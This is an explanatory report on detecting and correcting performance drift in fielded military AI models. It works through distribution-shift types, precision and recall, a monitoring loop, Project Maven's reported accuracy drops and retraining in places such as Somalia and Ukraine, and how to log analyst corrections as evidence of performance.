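# Monitoring fielded military AI for performance drift

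## Why fielded military models lose accuracy and what monitoring measures

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone video, recognise objects and sounds under water, and search and summarise text. All of these uses depend on a trained model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a mathematical function that learns patterns from data and then makes predictions on new data. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match a large set of examples. For a detector, each example is typically an image with a label, which records someone's judgement of what the image shows.

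A fielded model is one that a military unit uses in operations. Its weights usually stop changing at release, but its inputs depend on the place, season and enemy the unit faces. A difference between those inputs and the training data is a distribution shift. Performance drift is the resulting change, usually for the worse, in how well the unaltered model does its task. Monitoring means detecting, explaining and correcting this change. In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the Department of the Air Force (DAF) said deployed models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data.

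### Models in military use

The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, command software that grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, its computer-vision models search satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts review the labels. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that all US combatant commands use the software, and that satellite images that once took hours to reach commanders now arrive within minutes with detections already marked. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the number of users above 100,000. At that scale small declines in accuracy matter, because an error rate three percentage points higher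 leaves analysts thirty more errors to catch in every thousand detections.

Maven also contains language models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted a senior official comparing users' experience of ChatGPT and Grok in Maven with their experience of Anthropic's models, which the Pentagon was removing. Replacing one vendor's model with another makes the old measurements useless as a baseline, though it is not performance drift, because the model itself has changed.

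The best-documented trouble with changed conditions is in models that detect underwater targets. In 2022 the US Navy went to the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, because it was concerned that its models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, Verdict reported in 2024. This led to Project AMMO, a set of commercial tools for tracking, modifying and redeploying models on underwater drones. The project's early work focused on mine countermeasures, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). Latent AI, one of the contractors, says updating a model could previously take up to six months.

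Militaries have also tried other sonar systems in exercises. *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (Australian Department of Defence, 2025) describes Australian aircrew flying with models that classify undersea data on a P-8A patrol aircraft. *US Navy tests AI powered submarine hunter* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the US Navy tried a Lockheed Martin system in July 2026 on data from sonobuoys, which are floating acoustic sensors. Such trials do not show how a model performs over months of routine service.

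### How the data shift

The standard terms for distribution shift come from statistics. X is the input, such as an image, and Y is the truth about it, such as "tank" or "no tank". P(X) describes how often each kind of input turns up, P(Y) how common each kind of object is, and P(Y|X) how likely each answer is for a given input. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses this notation to distinguish three kinds of shift in hospital data, and the same definitions apply to military sensors.

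Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a detector might be trained only on dry-season images and still be in use when the vegetation comes in. A tank half hidden by leaves is still a tank, and a perfect model would recognize it. Real models are reliable only on inputs similar to their training data, so they may miss the tank or mistake a leafy shadow for one. The sea floor poses the same problem for the Navy. A Defense Innovation Unit official quoted by Latent AI contrasted the bottom of the Red Sea with the bottom off Hawaii. Clutter has a similar effect. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* is a call for small businesses to propose research that would bring performance in complex waters near the baseline for simple ones, which implies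 that performance is currently worse in complex waters.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the frequency of each kind of object, while P(X|Y), the appearance of each kind, stays the same. For example, a model might be trained on data from an area where one vehicle in ten is armoured, then used in an area where one in two hundred is. An ambiguous shape is now much more likely to be a lorry, but a model with its old weights will still classify such shapes as armour too often.

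Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, an enemy might start using a common type of civilian truck as a rocket launcher, with the rockets hidden under the usual canvas. "Civilian" is then no longer always the right label for that truck. Images of the roads look the same as before, so statistical tests on the images alone cannot detect the change. If the model only names the type of truck, its answers are still correct, and the outdated assumption is in whatever later step decides which trucks matter.

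A unit that redeploys will usually face a mix of the changes these definitions describe. Thomas Robinson of the software firm Domino Data Lab gave the example of underwater drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic and then sent to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*). The seabed and the proportion of mines to harmless debris would both differ. Some mines might also be of a type missing from the training data, in which case recalibrating the old model would not be enough and someone would have to collect sonar images of the new type. Robinson said his firm's technology would cut the preparation from a year to a week. That is a vendor's forecast, though the Navy has backed it with a contract worth up to $100 million (Reuters, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, 2026).

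Sensors also cause shifts, even when the scene is unchanged. The nearest published parallel is again medical. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in equipment and in data collection among the causes of decline. A replacement camera with a different resolution or colour response alters P(X) immediately, while wear, such as a scratched lens or an ageing hydrophone, alters it gradually. Severe wear can alter P(Y|X) as well, because two vehicles that used to look different may now produce the same smudge. Retraining cannot recover detail that the sensor no longer records, so the remedy is to repair the sensor.

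The long-term measurements of how quickly performance falls come from hospitals. Guan and colleagues describe a test of models that predicted deaths in hospital, using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training, then needed retraining as performance gradually declined. It would be unwise to expect military models to stay useful as long in a war, because forces may move from desert to forest and an enemy may study a model in order to defeat it.

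### Precision, recall and the trouble with "accuracy"

A detector can fail by reporting something that is not there or by missing something that is. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects present that it detects. With TP for true positives (correct detections), FP for false positives (false alarms) and FN for false negatives (misses), the formulas are:

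Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The textbook definition of accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right, including correct decisions not to flag something. A hypothetical detector examines 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are rocket launchers. It flags 50 vehicles and is right about 40. The table shows this case first, then three possible changes.

| Situation | Launchers present | Correct detections | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
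|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| New foliage hides launchers | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar farm machinery appears | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 71% | 100% | 98% |
| Enemy withdraws 40 launchers | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 44% | 80% | 99% |

Accuracy stays at 98% whether missed launchers double or false alarms double. In the last row, which shows a pure label shift, the detector classifies each vehicle just as it did at release, but more than half its alerts are now wrong even though accuracy has gone up. A detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate at release.

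"Accuracy" has no settled meaning for object detection in images, because nobody can count the places in a picture where a detector correctly reported no tank. A single percentage, such as those press reports have given for Maven, therefore needs a definition before anyone can compare it with another. False alarms and misses also have different consequences. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time and may endanger civilians if nobody catches it. A miss leaves a launcher free to fire, and nothing on the screen marks the error.

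Even separate figures for precision and recall can hide where a detector performs poorly. Suppose 40 of the 50 launchers stood in open desert and 10 in woodland, and the detector found 38 in the desert and 2 in the woodland. Overall recall is 80%, but it is 95% in the desert and only 20% in the woodland. A commander moving into woodland needs the woodland figure. Dolin and colleagues similarly note that an average can mask decline in a particular group of patients. For a military model, useful breakdowns would include terrain, weather, target type and individual sensor.

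Models usually also attach a confidence score to each output, and these scores can drift separately. Guan and colleagues review a study that followed models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the actual rates of injury. The same problem could affect a targeting screen that shows only detections above a fixed score.

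### The monitoring loop

Published accounts divide the work differently, but they describe much the same cycle:

1. Collect the inputs and outputs, with the time, place, sensor and model version, and as much ground truth as possible. Ground truth is what was really there, established independently of the model.
2. Compare recent data with a baseline from testing or from an earlier period of good service.
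3. Raise an alarm when the difference passes a limit fixed in advance.
4. Diagnose the cause and find out which conditions it affects.
5. Act on the diagnosis.
6. Verify that the action worked and did no damage elsewhere.

Guan and colleagues define an alarm that goes off when m(now) < m(baseline) − δ, where m is a performance measure such as recall and δ is the largest fall that users will tolerate. With a baseline of 80% and a δ of 10 points, recall below 70% triggers a review. There is no formula for choosing δ. Setting it too low causes false alarms about the model, in addition to the false alarms the model itself produces, while setting it too high lets a real decline continue undetected.

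The monitoring loop includes diagnosis because different causes of accuracy loss need different remedies. New vegetation calls for new training images, while a changed mix of vehicles may need only a different score threshold. If civilian trucks are converted into launchers, people must revise the labels. If the fault is confined to one aircraft, its camera may be the cause. In the meantime, a commander can restrict the model to conditions where it still works. Retraining is the slowest of these remedies because it produces new weights from updated data, which then require testing and release. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while gaining new ones. The National Academies therefore want a retrained model evaluated under both the earlier conditions and the new ones. Military Times relayed Lockheed Martin's statement that operators retrained its sonar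 models on new sounds "in minutes". That statement describes the speed of retraining (step 5), but evaluation (step 6) is needed to establish whether the helicopters' crews could still rely on the models for familiar sounds.

The monitoring loop tracks a population of inputs over time, which is a different task from checking each input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike the training data, such as a frame of pure glare, and it can produce a confident wrong answer even when the model is otherwise performing well. Inputs can also change as a group while each one looks ordinary. If the enemy withdraws most of its launchers, for example, the change may appear only in the tally over several weeks. Checking each image can stop a bad output from reaching a user, but it will not measure a slow decline in recall.

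Monitoring also differs from testing before release, although Naveed and colleagues reasonably call it an extension of testing. Testers choose their cases and normally know the right answers, whereas in the field the cases depend on the enemy and the weather, and the answers may arrive late or never. The Air Force traditionally conducts developmental testing, then operational testing, then fielding. The National Academies concluded that this sequence fails for AI because the need to test continues after fielding. Tests before release still provide the first baseline for monitoring.

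### How mature the practice is

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as "nascent". The survey draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, one of them for federal agencies, including the defence department. It records difficulties at nearly every step of the monitoring loop. Participants lacked good ground truth, asked whether anyone had established baselines, wanted agreed thresholds for corrective action, and were unclear about what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. One asked the basic question of how to detect that a model has gone stale. Another asked how to monitor a model inside an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection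 and is common in military settings.

The NIST document reports what practitioners said and wrote, and focuses on generative AI. It is good evidence that they have no agreed method, but it doesn't show how often fielded models fail. Monitoring tools are somewhat better for older kinds of model, such as image detectors. Across 136 studies, Naveed and colleagues found that tools for tracking performance and drift were more mature than those for concerns such as fairness. Available tools may still go unused. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment. In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and they knew of no off-the-shelf product that met its needs for retraining models across scattered bases.

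## Project Maven's reported accuracy and retraining cycles

Project Maven has the fullest public record of fielded models failing in new surroundings and of engineers retraining them in response. That record consists of only a handful of percentages published between 2017 and 2026, most of them from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, whose book on the programme came out in 2026.

### The first deployments

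In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first algorithms to a war zone to pick out people, cars and types of building in video from the ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. The software ran on the computers that received the drone's video. A few days into the trial it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists*. Just over a week in, its accuracy was around 80%. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days.

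Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general overseeing the project, attributed the need for refinement to differences in scenery. The team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, but a real location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that certain training videos lacked, which is a covariate shift. Shanahan said the algorithms still worked, and that the first five days in a new place were for refining them. When the software mislabelled something, an analyst corrected it, which helped it learn.

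The rise from 60% to 80% is decent evidence that quick updates on site can help. It doesn't measure drift, because nobody published the model's score on the archived video, so the size of any fall on arrival is unknown. The model may have been weak everywhere. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in wars because he thought they would improve no other way. The stock of training data was also growing fast. Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January. If some of the new images went into the December updates, part of the gain came from general improvement in the model rather than adaptation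 to the site.

Accounts differ on where this happened. Government Executive placed the trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, and Allen described it as part of the fight against ISIS. According to Manson's book, as reviewed in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the team met its end-of-2017 deadline in Somalia, where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Most likely, there were two sites. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson, dates Maven's arrival in Somalia and in the Iraq and Syria conflicts to December 2017.

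Manson described Maven's problems in Somalia to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so they might detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, which made the marks on the screen flicker. They also marked far too much. The team then sent someone who knew how drone analysts work to join the analysts, persuade them to try again and help adjust the display, such as by deciding whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob that might hide a weapon on the shoulder. Later, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

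That figure and the 80% from the same period could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose a video shows 50 people and vehicles. A detector that correctly marks 40 of them has found 80%. If it also marks 60 rocks and shadows, 60% of its 100 detections are wrong. An official could truthfully report the 80% while an analyst complained about the 60%.

### Exercises and the 90-day cycle

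According to Kraus, Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google let its Maven contract lapse in 2019 after staff protests. A start-up, Xnor.ai, maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended the work. A model can keep running without its maintainer, but when conditions change, someone needs the data, tools and contract to retrain it.

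From 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on interviews with the soldiers, officials and contractors involved. It describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production, timed to match the exercises. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they told the developers, who quickly improved its performance across different weather conditions.

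This is the clearest public example of Maven's users noticing a decline in performance themselves. Probasco gives no figure for the decline or the recovery. Soldiers can notice a decline more easily in an exercise than in a war, because the organisers know where the practice targets are.

The 90 days are also the closest thing to a published update interval for Maven, though they apply to the whole platform and not specifically to the weights of its vision models. At least 21 companies took part, and the contractor ECS Federal added and dropped AI suppliers as the work went on. A detector that did better at one exercise than at the previous one might therefore have come from a different company.

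### The Philippines and Ukraine

Much of Maven's early training video came from the Middle East. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, a news magazine about China, Manson said that even once the algorithms were good enough in the desert, they could not recognise anything in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. She said accuracy fell to 30% or lower, but did not say when this happened.

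Maven's performance collapsed again in Ukraine, where its detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. After Russia invaded in February 2022, US European Command and the 18th Airborne Corps set up a cell to find Russian forces and share their locations with the Ukrainians. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not recognise tanks or tell which ones had their turrets blown off, so the cell could not use them to assess battle damage.

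These failures probably needed different repairs. Snow changes the background, so the natural remedy is more snowy pictures with the usual labels. Tanks had been scarce in the counter-insurgency footage that Maven began with, so the developers needed more images of tanks. Missing turrets are harder to address if the training images are labeled only "tank". A model trained on those labels cannot classify a tank as wrecked, so people have to relabel the images before retraining can help.

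The Americans gathered more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and got the vendors to retrain their algorithms. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said this retraining happened "overnight", with calls to Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to demand a better algorithm. She told The Wire China that the scores "started to come back up" but that it took time. The two descriptions are compatible if a single training run took a night and the full cycle of collecting, labelling and retraining took weeks. Neither interview gives the score after retraining.

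By May 2022, Kraus writes, the corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, on some days 70 of them and once 267. These counts show that the cell had become productive, but not how accurate the models were, because the cell also had human analysts and other kinds of intelligence, and the counts don't measure what the models missed.

The comparison that other outlets have repeated most comes from Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast based on Manson's reporting. The presenter said that humans at the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, and Maven closer to 60%. Experts had told Manson that Maven's accuracy could drop as low as 30% when an image contained snow or cloud, or when it was searching for a new type of object.

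If these figures described the models of early 2024, the models still had a large weakness in snow after being retrained for Ukraine. But the experts may have been remembering the first weeks of the invasion, and the podcast does not give the date of the tests. *NYT* (York, 2024), a *Kyiv Independent* article from that April, also dropped the qualification "as low as" and gave the figure for snow as 30%.

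### Chinese ships and sea spray

In 2023 the Pentagon started a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels before a war in the Pacific, rather than during one, and train algorithms to detect them, partly for use on cheap drones that might help defend Taiwan. In the summer of 2025 officials showed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that an algorithm could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Bateman that the algorithms could do this "sometimes", and told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, despite the enormous amount of data.

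Sea spray was one problem for some of the algorithms, which worked on video from small boats with a single camera. A drop of water on the lens could interrupt the tracking of a ship. Retraining cannot fix this, but Manson suggests that a boat with several lenses would be less vulnerable.

The algorithms also arrived late and were hard to fit to many different drones. Some drone makers saw no need for them because they had their own vision software, although Manson understood that those firms had trained it on much less data. A good laboratory score would therefore not have guaranteed that the boats carried a good model.

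Manson also heard an argument for tolerating more error at sea. A weapon that misses a ship usually hits water, while one that misses in a city may hit civilians, so an algorithm might be good enough for a stretch of ocean that civilian ships had left, even if it could not tell ships apart or sometimes lost track of one. In monitoring terms, commanders would accept a lower baseline or a larger δ, the permitted fall below it. The argument holds only if the civilian ships have left and the algorithm does not mistake friendly vessels for hostile ones.

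### What the percentages can bear

The table sets out the published figures with the wording that came with them.

| Setting | Reported figure | What the figure describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanEagle video, December 2017 | About 60%, then about 80% | Objects identified correctly | Government Executive, reporting on Shanahan's team |
| Early use in Somalia | Under 50% | Detections that were correct | Manson's book, as reviewed by Kraus |
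| Philippines, undated | 30% or lower | "Accuracy" | Manson in The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 10–30%, then rising | "Detection scores" | Manson in The Wire China |
| 18th Airborne Corps, published 2024 | Maven about 60%, humans about 84% | Tanks identified correctly | Bloomberg |
| Snow, cloud or new object type, published 2024 | As low as 30% | Tanks or other objects identified correctly | Experts quoted by Bloomberg |

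Only the Somali figure corresponds clearly to a standard measure, precision. "Correctly identify a tank" could mean recall, or it could mean the share of objects that Maven named correctly after someone had pointed them out, which is a much easier task. The figures of 80% for 2017 and 60% for 2024 do not establish that Maven's accuracy fell, because the objects, sensors and models all changed, and the measure probably did too.

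The figures also come without sample sizes. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n independent objects, the approximate 95% range for the true improvement is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

If each of the 2017 scores rested on 1,000 objects, the uncertainty range for the 20-point improvement would be about 16 to 24 points. With 50 objects each, it would be about 2 to 38. Video makes it easy to overestimate the sample size. A minute of film of one parked lorry, at 30 frames a second, contains 1,800 frames but only one lorry, and a detector that identifies it correctly in the first second will probably do so in the last.

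The drops in accuracy in the Philippines and Ukraine are easier to believe than any exact number attached to them, because the reports describe models that were close to useless, and users would notice that without statistics. Probasco's team, which did its own interviews, also heard from soldiers that weather degraded an algorithm.

Maven's team at first struggled to judge its algorithms, Manson said, partly because it had no human baseline. Bloomberg later reported a human figure of 84%, but only for tanks and with no separate figure for snow. People also do worse when cloud covers part of an image, so the 24-point gap might be wider or narrower in bad weather. Maven's developers objected to the comparison itself because they wanted an algorithm to search far more territory than people could and flag objects for people to check. On that view, a detector with 60% recall could be valuable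 over an area that nobody would otherwise have examined, provided its users did not treat a lack of detections as proof that nothing was there.

Even a perfect detection score would be little evidence that the resulting strikes hit the right people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, where Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the dispute was over who was inside, which a vehicle-detection score does not measure. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting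 more accurate or reduced harm, though this is very difficult to test firmly either way because the number of strikes Maven aided is classified.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from officials or from Manson's reporting. The interviews, the book excerpt and Kraus's review all repeat her findings on accuracy, and Bloomberg's 2024 figures also come from her. She conducted hundreds of interviews for the book, but Kraus raises the possibility that she sometimes got a curated view, since the programme's budget is classified and the military has for years exempted Maven from freedom of information requests. The reported failures are more credible than the reported fixes, because the people who built Maven had little to gain from telling a reporter that it could not recognise a tank and a good deal to gain from saying that they had fixed it.

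### Separating retraining from other changes

In every reported recovery, several things changed at once. During the 2017 trial, the team refined the algorithm while analysts were correcting it and a much larger training set was in preparation. In Somalia, fine-tuning came with a new display and a helper who worked beside the analysts. A better display can lead analysts to use a tool they had ignored even if the model hasn't changed, so renewed use is not evidence of better detection.

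Changes in the models' accuracy are harder to explain in Ukraine because, while the vendors were retraining them, the Americans also brought in more satellite coverage and the snow melted. Even an unchanged model would probably have scored better in May than in February. According to Bloomberg, Maven Smart System went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in the first ten months of the effort to help Ukraine, or roughly one every six days. These were improvements to the platform, which combines many data feeds and tools, and Bloomberg does not say how many included new model weights.

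Running the old and new weights on the same images isolates the effect of retraining. For example, if the old model scored 20% on February's images and the new one scored 60% on May's, the apparent gain is 40 percentage points. If the old model scores 45% on May's images, 25 of those points came from easier conditions and 15 from retraining. This test takes little work for anyone who has kept the old weights and a set of reliably labeled images. No such comparison for Maven is public.

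The test images must also be new to the retrained model. The column outside Kyiv provided many pictures of similar tanks in a line on a road. A model trained on some of them would do well on the rest but might still miss a single tank under trees, so a score from the column alone would overstate how far its accuracy had recovered.

Training on snow and Russian armour might have made Maven's models worse in the desert, an instance of the catastrophic forgetting that the National Academies warned about. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, US Central Command used Maven to help find targets in Iraq and Syria, rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea. Schuyler Moore, the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the shift to a faster pace was fairly seamless, and credited about a year of digital exercises. Her account describes the command's readiness more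 than the models' accuracy. The vendors may also keep separate models for separate terrains, in which case the desert model may never have been trained on snow, but public accounts do not establish whether they do.

Manson has described algorithmic drift as a tendency to become less accurate with use over time, but the large drops in accuracy reported for Maven followed moves to a new place or a new kind of war. Nobody has published a series of scores for an unchanged Maven model in one region over months or years. Maven's record therefore shows how badly a model can perform when conditions change abruptly, but it doesn't provide a rate of gradual decline that could be used to set a retraining schedule.

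### Maven in late 2026

Most of Maven's 100,000 or more users joined recently. CSIS put the number at more than 20,000 in May 2025, and a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper said it was still about 50,000 in January 2026, before the war with Iran began. The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*) and has since opened the system to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Coast Guard included Maven in an updated plan in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

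Officials describe Maven's results by speed and volume. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, an average of about 340 a day. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's vision models, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures don't measure accuracy, and no one can calculate the vision models' error rate from the number of strikes, because people choose the targets and many come from other intelligence.

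In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Harper reported the order eight days before the deadline but did not report that it had been carried out. The Pentagon has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven Smart System and a related network in fiscal 2027. The CDAO, which runs the system, became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. Steadier funding should make regular retraining easier to pay for, but program-of-record status does not by itself require the Pentagon to publish test results.

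As of early December 2026, there is no public accuracy figure for the vision models now in service and no public schedule for retraining them. Bloomberg's figures are almost three years old, and the 90-day cycle that Probasco described belongs to one corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS says that by all accounts the platform's performance has improved dramatically since then, but the measure it cites is the number of staff a targeting cell needs. In interviews from the first half of 2026, Manson said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the new autonomous drones, but she gave no percentage.

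## Sensor data and operator corrections as evidence of performance

A unit can calculate the precision or recall of a fielded model only if someone has kept a record of what the model reported and what was actually there. Analysts already confirm, reject and relabel detections as part of their work, as they did for the Maven team in 2017, so the easiest way to build this record is to have software save each operator correction. Because analysts mostly look at what the model has flagged, their corrections are decent evidence about false alarms but very poor evidence about misses.

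### What to record about one detection

Suppose a drone films a farm track at 14:02. The detector draws a box around a shape, labels it "military truck" with a confidence score of 0.71, and sends it to the screen because the unit displays anything above 0.60. An analyst looks at it for four seconds, decides that it is a tractor with a trailer and changes the label. The next morning another drone flies lower and films the tractor at close range. A monitoring team that comes to this case a month later needs the following:

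| Record | In this case | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full frame, or a crop around the box | Checking the label again; running a new model on the same image |
| Model | Version number and display threshold (0.60) | Keeping results from different models and settings apart |
| Output | Box, "military truck", 0.71 | Comparing scores with how often the model is right |
| Sensor | Which camera, zoom, daylight or infrared | Telling a camera fault from a model fault |
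| Place and time | Position of drone and target, 14:02 | Breaking results down by terrain and season; finding later reports |
| Operator's action | Relabelled "tractor", by whom, after four seconds | Obtaining a label and judging how much care went into it |
| Later outcome | The close-range film | Checking the analyst as well as the model |

The close-range film is nearer to ground truth than the analyst's verdict, which is only a label. Without the film, nobody could be sure whether the model or the analyst had made the mistake.

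Much of the detector's part of this record can be sent with the video. MISB ST 0903 is a military standard for describing objects that software finds in moving images. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists its fields, which include a time stamp, frame number, source sensor, field of view, bounding box and confidence level. A video player described in Haivision's *Monitoring VMTI Metadata* also displays the algorithm's name and version number. But the detector writes this metadata before an analyst sees the frame, so the software has to store the analyst's verdict separately and link it to the right target in the right frame so that the two can be compared.

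The standard also has separate fields for the number of targets detected in a frame and the number reported. A growing gap between them may mean that someone has raised the display threshold or that the model has become less confident. Keeping scores below the threshold helps distinguish threshold problems from model problems. A missed truck that the detector scored at 0.58 would have appeared on the screen with a lower threshold, but a truck for which it drew no box would not have. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), which came out of a US commission on AI and national security, recommends documenting thresholds and the error rates that users will accept, and warns that performance varies with settings and workload.

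Field of view may look like a technicality, but it determines how much detail the model gets. For a target of length L at range R, seen side on by a camera with an image W pixels wide and a field of view θ, the number of pixels across the target is roughly:

W × L / (2R × tan(θ/2))

A 7-metre lorry 5 kilometres away is about 77 pixels long in a 1,920-pixel-wide image when the camera's field of view is 2 degrees, and about 8 pixels long when it is 20 degrees. If a new crew prefers the wide view, the model's performance may drop sharply even though the terrain, the enemy and the camera are the same. If the log doesn't include the zoom setting, the drop would look like unexplained drift.

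A unit may be able to store or send only crops because of the limits on moving data back from the field. A crop is enough to tell whether a shape was a tractor, but it can't show a launcher under the trees at the other edge of the frame. The unit therefore also has to keep some full frames, including ones in which the model found nothing.

### Turning corrections into scores and training data

Calculating a model's precision from operator corrections is simple once the unit has decided what counts as correct. Suppose analysts review 200 detections. They confirm 150, reject 30 because nothing of interest is there, and relabel 20 as a different type of vehicle. The model's precision is (150 + 20) / 200, or 85%, if it only has to find vehicles of any type, but 150 / 200, or 75%, if it also has to identify the type.

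Suppose that another 100 detections got no response. Software that counts these as confirmed would put the precision for vehicle types at 250 / 300, or 83%, a gain of eight points that comes entirely from unreviewed detections. The log needs a separate entry for "not reviewed", and ideally one for "can't tell", because an analyst who can only confirm or reject a blurry detection will label it even when they can't tell what it is.

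The same clicks supply training data. Relabelling a tractor gives its image a better label, rejecting a rock adds an example of background that the model should learn to ignore, and confirming a truck adds a picture of one in the current snow or dust. This data is current and easy to collect, but someone should check at least a sample of it before retraining, because the model will learn as readily from careless clicks, and from any false corrections an enemy manages to plant, as from good ones.

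Scoring every video frame separately would count one parked lorry hundreds of times. The programming library for ST 0903 that West Ridge Systems documents has separate sets of fields for targets and tracks, a track being the same object followed over time. Scoring each track once comes closer to what a commander wants to know. Haivision's player keeps a target in its list after it has left the picture, for as long as the video stream stays connected, so the length of the list does not show how many targets are in view.

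### Why the log misses a fall in recall

In a hypothetical area with 100 vehicles, analysts review every detection and never make a mistake. In the first month, the model finds 80 of the vehicles and raises 20 false alarms. By the second month the leaves are out, and the model finds 50 vehicles and raises 12 false alarms.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Detections that analysts review | 100 | 62 |
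| Confirmed | 80 | 50 |
| Rejected | 20 | 12 |
| Vehicles missed, which nobody reviews | 20 | 50 |
| Precision | 80% | 81% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

The model now misses half the vehicles, yet the share of detections that analysts reject has barely changed. A dashboard built on the correction log would therefore show steady or very slightly improved performance. More analyst feedback on detections would not help, because the analysts have already judged every detection correctly.

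The fall from 100 detections to 62 is an ambiguous clue, because the number of confirmed detections equals recall multiplied by the number of vehicles present. Fifty confirmations could come from 100 vehicles at 50% recall, or from about 62 vehicles at 80% recall if the enemy had driven the rest away. Outside an exercise, the unit is usually still trying to find out how many vehicles are present, so it can't use that number to tell the two cases apart.

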